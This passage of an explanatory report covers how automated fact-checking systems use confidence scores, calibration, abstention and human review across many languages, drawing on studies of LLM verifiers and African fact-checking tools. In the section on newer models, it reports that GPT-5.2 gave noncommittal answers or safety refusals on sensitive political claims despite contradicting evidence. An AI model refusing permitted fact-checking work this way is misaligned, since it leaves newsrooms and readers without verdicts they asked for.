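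When the search finds nothing reliable, the system can search again or abstain. Usmanova and colleagues found that a system that kept searching did better on AVeriTeC than one that searched once, but it still scored far below the level reached with the annotators' evidence. If further searches also fail, the system should output Not Enough Information and list what it searched and which sources it rejected. A local fact-checker who sees that list can trace the story to its source, as the fact-checkers in Glockner's sample did, or phone the university and ask.

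## Confidence, refusals and human review in use

A fact-checking system that covers many languages with a small staff has to decide which verdicts to publish automatically and which a person should review first. Most systems would base this decision on the verifier's confidence, which is its estimate of the probability that the verdict is right. When confidence is too low, the system abstains by withholding the verdict or passing the claim to a person.

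Abstaining is different from answering NEI, which is a verdict about the evidence. A verifier can have very high confidence that a set of search results doesn't settle the rumour about the Emir of Kano, but low confidence about whether the university's statement refutes it.

### Calibration and coverage

A verifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 are right. Suppose a verifier checks 100 claims with these results:

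| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The verifier is overconfident in the first row and calibrated in the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each row by its share of the verdicts:

- ECE = 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

Coverage is the share of claims that get a verdict. If the system answers every claim, its coverage is 100% and its accuracy is 65%. If it answers only when confidence is at least 0.8, coverage falls to 50% and accuracy on the claims it answers rises to 70%.

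A developer could remove the calibration error by having the software report 0.7 wherever the model gives 0.9. The reported confidence would then match the accuracy, but the system would still answer the same 50 claims and get 15 of them wrong. For the system to do better, the verifier's confidence has to rank right verdicts above wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The verifier in the example scores 0.55. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence in every answer. This model is calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to trust.

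### Nine LLMs and 5,000 claims

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine LLMs, all from 2024 or earlier, on 5,000 claims in 47 languages. The claims came from 174 fact-checking organisations, which had rated each one plainly true or false. The models had no search tool, so they relied on what they had learned in training.

Three of the four prompts were in the claim's own language. One asked whether the claim was true, one whether it was false, and one which of the two it was. The fourth prompt, in English, told the model to act as a professional fact-checker. Two annotators read each answer to the first three prompts and accepted it as a verdict only if it was definite. An answer that contained "probably" counted as an abstention.

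GPT-4o's accuracy on the claims it answered reached 89%, but its coverage could fall below 40%. Llama 2 7B had a coverage of up to 88% and was right about 60% of the time. That is close to the 59% that a program would get by calling every claim false. The figures for Portuguese show what this trade-off would mean for 1,000 claims:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 219 | 51 | 730 |
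| Llama 2 7B | 517 | 303 | 180 |

GPT-4 makes far fewer mistakes, but it leaves almost three-quarters of the work to people. Qazi and colleagues also use a score that counts every abstention as a success. On this score, GPT-4 gets about 95% here and Llama 70%. A program that never answered would score 100%, so the score means little unless coverage is reported with it.

Qazi and colleagues compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which less competent people overestimate their ability. The comparison is strained, because coverage measures how often a model gives a definite answer, which also depends on how its developer trained it to handle sensitive topics. The reasoning model o1-preview, which they tested only with the fact-checker prompt, is an exception to the pattern, with 72% coverage and 84% accuracy. It cost $88.75 per 1,000 claims in November 2024, against $2.22 for GPT-4o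 and less than $0.10 for the smallest models. They worry that poorly funded organisations will choose the cheap models, which answer confidently and are often wrong.

The fact-checker prompt improved accuracy on answered claims for every model. It also made the small models answer more often, including on claims where they should have abstained.

Accuracy was up to 4.3% lower in Portuguese and Hindi than in English, and coverage was lower than in English in every other language compared. The region a claim was about made more difference than its language. Five of the models were 6.2 to 12.1% less accurate on 1,000 claims about the Global South than on 1,000 claims about the Global North. Coverage was also 22 to 28% lower for most of the larger models and about 12% lower for Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and o1-preview.

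The study provides little evidence about any single low-resource language. English, Portuguese, Spanish and Hindi account for 3,427 of the claims, and the other 43 languages average about 37 claims each.

### Five LLMs and 61,514 claims

Saju, Bleier and colleagues (*Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, 2025) ran a larger test without search. They combined X-FACT with newer fact-checks to get 61,514 claims in 30 languages, including Telugu, Bengali, Sinhala and Assamese but no language from sub-Saharan Africa. The models could answer "true", "false" or "no verdict".

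GPT-4o answered only 57% of the claims but has an accuracy of 73%, so the accuracy figures must exclude claims without a verdict. The last two columns of the table are calculated on that basis and show each model's right and wrong verdicts as a share of all claims.

| Model | No verdict | Accuracy when answering | Right, of all claims | Wrong, of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | **73.3%** | 41.8% | **15.2%** |
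| GPT-3.5 | 16.6% | 69.4% | **57.9%** | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 63.8% | 57.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 54.6% | 40.6% | 33.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 53.4% | 33.8% | 29.5% |

GPT-4o made the fewest mistakes, while the older GPT-3.5 gave the most correct verdicts. Mixtral withheld more than a third of its verdicts and was still wrong on nearly half of the rest, so a high refusal rate doesn't mean that a model refuses the claims it would get wrong. Llama 3.1 70B refused more often than the smaller Llama model and was also less accurate, which doesn't fit the pattern that Qazi and colleagues found.

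None of the accuracy figures is impressive. Qazi and colleagues collected 137,393 clearly rated claims, of which 91% were false, so a program that always answered "false" might have matched GPT-4o. The changing mix of claims could also explain why GPT-4o, surprisingly, did better on claims from after its training data ended (80.5%) than on earlier ones (72.6%). Saju and colleagues suggest that the models judge partly by tone and plausibility.

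All five models were less accurate on claims worded as facts than on claims worded as opinions. GPT-4o's accuracy was 64.8% on facts and 78.8% on opinions. GPT-3.5's error rate ranged from 12.5% in Dutch to 49.9% in Serbian, although differences between fact-checking sites probably account for some of this variation.

Neither study gave the models any evidence. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 LLMs on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. The models did poorly on their own and better when given selected evidence.

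### Are newer models better judges of their own answers?

Excessive caution is still a problem. In *LiveFact* (2026), a test built on recent news, GPT-5.2 received evidence contradicting 1,390 false claims and labelled 83% of the claims correctly. Most of its errors were noncommittal answers or safety refusals on sensitive political news. Such errors take up some of a newsroom's time, but they are much less harmful than labelling false claims true.

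The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one, but these scores are often unreliable. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested this approach with five large models from Chinese developers, using 200 questions from each of three medical tests. On the easiest test, Qwen3.7-Plus had an AUROC of 0.87. On the specialist test, the five models scored between 0.41 and 0.61. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest score, which was below the chance level of 0.5, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

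For multiple-choice questions, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers were the best-calibrated measure of confidence. Repeated sampling, which measures agreement among several answers to the same question, came second, and confidence scores stated by the model came last. The method in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) combines the first two measures and searches for more evidence when they are weak.

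Agreement between different models is another possible signal. Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that five leading LLMs disagreed on 63% of 1,000 claims that users had sent to a fact-checking platform. The models rated claims on a five-grade scale, so some of their ratings may differ by only one grade, such as "false" against "mostly false". But a newsroom that sent every disagreement to a person would still have 630 of the 1,000 claims to review.

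### One threshold for every language

A developer who sets one confidence threshold for all languages will usually send more answers to human reviewers in the languages that have the fewest of them. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,000 requests to a voice assistant, each in 51 languages. Three commercial models picked what the user wanted from 59 options, and software accepted an answer only if its probability was at least 0.9. The table gives the percentage of requests handled without a person.

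| Model | English | Swahili | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 59 | 36 | 27 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 75 | 41 | 47 |
| Perplexity Decider | 78 | 48 | 55 |

With gpt-6-luna, people have to review 410 of every 1,000 requests in English and 640 of every 1,000 in Swahili. Lower accuracy explains only part of this difference. When a model answered both versions of a request correctly, the English version still passed the confidence threshold more often, by an average of 9 to 12 percentage points across the other 50 languages.

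Translating each request into English reduced that gap to about 1 point. Translation also seems to help with requests first written in an African language. Of 622 requests that native speakers wrote in 16 African languages, gpt-6-luna handled 41% in the original and 75% in human English translation. But these were short everyday requests, which are probably easier to translate than a rumour full of local references.

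In every language, at most 8.2% of the answers that passed the threshold were wrong. In a smaller test by Yao and colleagues, up to 29% of the Urdu answers that passed the threshold were wrong. The second result is more worrying for fact-checking because the models had to decide whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, which is nearly the verifier's task.

Grimbly tested seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on exam questions in English and 16 African languages. Their AUROC, based on answer probabilities, was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. On a sentence-comparison task like the one in Urdu, it was 0.78 and 0.58, respectively. Grimbly also measured the share of African-language exam questions a model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, before its error rate exceeded its English one. The average was 7.6%.

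Low accuracy explains about half of the shortfall, since even a perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed only 50.8% coverage. The rest comes from poor ranking. As in the example with 100 verdicts, recalibration didn't raise coverage, which stayed at 7.5% even though the average calibration error in the African languages fell from 0.43 to about 0.05.

Confidence may rank answers poorly in these languages because the questions are harder for the models, since it also ranks answers poorly on hard English questions. Grimbly's comparisons can't fully separate this explanation from a weakness in the confidence signal itself. Either way, a newsroom can't reuse a threshold tuned on English claims. The models are small, though, and stronger ones would probably answer many more questions at the same error rate.

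### RealTiCheck: claims less than a day old

Most tests use old claims that fact-checkers have already settled. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, built a system called RealTiCheck for new ones. It works roughly as follows:

1. Search the web for news reports about the claim.
2. Keep only relevant documents, and optionally only mainstream news sources.
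3. Have an LLM judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. Combine the evidence, and label the claim supported if the share that supports it reaches a threshold.

Suppose the search finds eight usable reports and three of them, or 37.5%, support the claim. A threshold of 25% makes the verdict "supported", while majority voting or a threshold of 75% makes it "not supported". Arya and colleagues found that majority voting often did worse than a well-chosen threshold.

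RealTiCheck reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 on existing benchmarks. Keeping only relevant documents improved macro-F1 by 14.7%, keeping only mainstream sources by 5.9%, and doing both by 19.1%. The task has only two verdicts, so it is easier than the three-label or seven-label tests.

Arya and colleagues then hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to check 174 claims less than 24 hours old. With a threshold of 75%, the fact-checkers agreed with 88% of RealTiCheck's "supported" labels. This threshold suits routine work, where a newsroom wants few false claims labelled as supported. A threshold of 25% gave the best balance between precision and recall, with an F1 of 0.83 for supported claims. F1 rose to 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, so some of the system's apparent errors were on claims that professionals also disagree about.

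This is better evidence about real use than a benchmark score, because the system could not have taken the answers to most of these claims from published fact-checks. But the headline results aren't broken down by language, so they don't show how well the system would work in Hausa or Urdu. The design might cause problems in those languages because "not supported" covers both claims that reports contradict and claims that no report mentions. A true story that only a Hausa radio station has covered would get the same label as a hoax, and the filter for mainstream news would make this more likely.

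### Dubawa's tools in West Africa

Dubawa, a fact-checking organisation that belongs to the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development (CJID) in Abuja, Nigeria, has few staff to cover many languages. It launched two AI tools in May 2024.

The first is a chatbot on WhatsApp and on Dubawa's website. A user sends a claim and gets a verdict within seconds. Ismail reports in *Building AI That Knows Africa* that the developers connected the chatbot to Dubawa's database of past fact-checks, so it can presumably match claims against these as well as look for evidence. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), it also retrieves current information from the web. Dubawa's *Disinformation spreads wider than fact checking* explains that WhatsApp was chosen because rumours there circulate in private groups, which fact-checkers can't monitor. Forwarding a message to the chatbot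 brings it to the fact-checkers' attention.

The second tool, Dubawa Audio, monitors radio. Ohamadike (2026), in *Africa’s dominant news source is underprepared for AI disinformation*, cites a survey of 38 African countries in which 59% of people got news from radio at least a few times a week, more than from any other source. Few stations publish transcripts, so a false claim on air is hard to trace afterwards. According to Akinremi, the software transcribes broadcasts from Nigerian and Ghanaian stations, picks out possible falsehoods and ranks them for human fact-checkers, who decide the verdict. This division of labour is sensible because an error in the transcript wastes a few minutes of a fact-checker's time but doesn't mislead the public.

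Dubawa publishes fact-checks in Hausa, Igbo, Krio and Yorùbá as well as English, but this doesn't show that the chatbot or the speech recogniser works well in all of them. TRILOGUE's weak Kazakh transcripts are a reason to test each language separately.

Public evidence of the tools' effect is thin. Monsur Hussain, who led the chatbot's development, told Ismail that it had verified more than 6,000 claims and that people in over 32 African countries had used it. That is about seven claims a day since the launch, in a region where Nigeria alone has 148 million active internet subscriptions. A CJID researcher said that before the chatbot, monitoring by hand had sometimes taken days. The usage figures and these comments come from the organisation that built the tool, and they don't include how often its verdicts are right. Hussain's standard for success is whether people learn to check a message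 before forwarding it, which would take a survey or an experiment to measure.

Other African fact-checkers have the same difficulty. One of them says in Press Council's *Francophone media normalise fact-checking with creativity* that the effect is qualitative and hard to measure by audience size. Faso Check in Burkina Faso relies on feedback from radio listening clubs, whose members discuss what they have heard.

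Tech Economy's *MyAIFactChecker fact checks information in three main Nigerian languages in 30 seconds* describes a Nigerian fact-checking service for Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá that also offers Swahili, Arabic and French. The 30-second figure comes from the developer and isn't evidence of accuracy. D+C's *Six key takeaways from the Africa Facts Summit 2026* (2026) mentions a chatbot that fact-checkers in the Arab world developed together. It verifies claims and helps trace their sources. The same article notes that people in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, get much of their news from WhatsApp groups and markets. A chatbot can reach people in the WhatsApp groups but not in the markets.

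### Has AI-first fact-checking arrived?

Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, thinks the argument about whether to use AI first is over. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes an agent that he tuned on a couple of hundred examples and left to check 82 photos from X overnight. One photo was supposed to show Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying a video game together. The agent noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found that this edition came out in June 2005. Caulfield calls many of the checks brilliant and predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will supervise a mostly automated process that handles claims in batches.

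The examples are impressive and make the prediction plausible for organisations with good tools, but they don't show how reliable the agent is, because Caulfield doesn't report how many errors it made. Many of the checks also relied on older fact-checks, and others on press photos, release dates and celebrity interviews. There may be no such sources for a photo of a market in Kano.

Caulfield also writes that the output "requires human validation", so the disagreement is about how much checking people still have to do. If validating each result took ten minutes, the 82 photos would take almost 14 hours. A reviewer who only glanced at them would finish in a morning, but might miss a wrong verdict that had a convincing explanation.

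Fact-checkers need more than a verdict from a system. The interviews in *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022) describe editors who approve each claim before work begins, weigh the harm it could do, and help find sources, data and experts. A named editor can answer for the result and correct it. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of people checking data-based articles, 13 of 22 participants let AI make the first assessment but kept the final decision. They trusted it more when they could see its reasoning, and one went through the code behind an answer.

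Reviewers need to check explanations too. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI still added unsupported claims when given the source document. Their hallucination rates ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% on a public ranking from October 2026. A reviewer therefore has to open the cited page, which for a Wolof claim may require someone who reads both Wolof and French.

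A confident wrong verdict does the most damage where few people can review verdicts in the language. If a system wrongly labels a true warning about a contaminated well as Refuted, English-speaking readers might complain within the hour, but in a small language the mistake can circulate for days under the fact-checker's name. A confidence threshold doesn't catch this kind of mistake, because it sends reviewers only the verdicts with low confidence scores.

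The cost of such mistakes can be built into the threshold. Let *r* be the cost of having a person review a verdict, *L* the harm from publishing a wrong one, and *p* the verifier's confidence. Publishing without review makes sense only if the expected harm is less than the cost of review:

- (1 − *p*) × *L* < *r*, or *p* > 1 − *r* / *L*

If the harm from a wrong verdict equals the cost of 20 human reviews, the threshold is 0.95. If errors in Wolof do twice as much harm because they last longer, the threshold rises to 0.975. These thresholds work only if *p* is calibrated in that language, which a team has to measure on local claims.

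A team can also check a random sample of the verdicts that passed the threshold. If 8% of them are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 98% chance of including at least one error. At ten minutes per verdict, checking 50 takes one person about a day, and the team can repeat the check every month. If nobody on the staff or among its partners can read a language, it is safer to send users the sources without a verdict.
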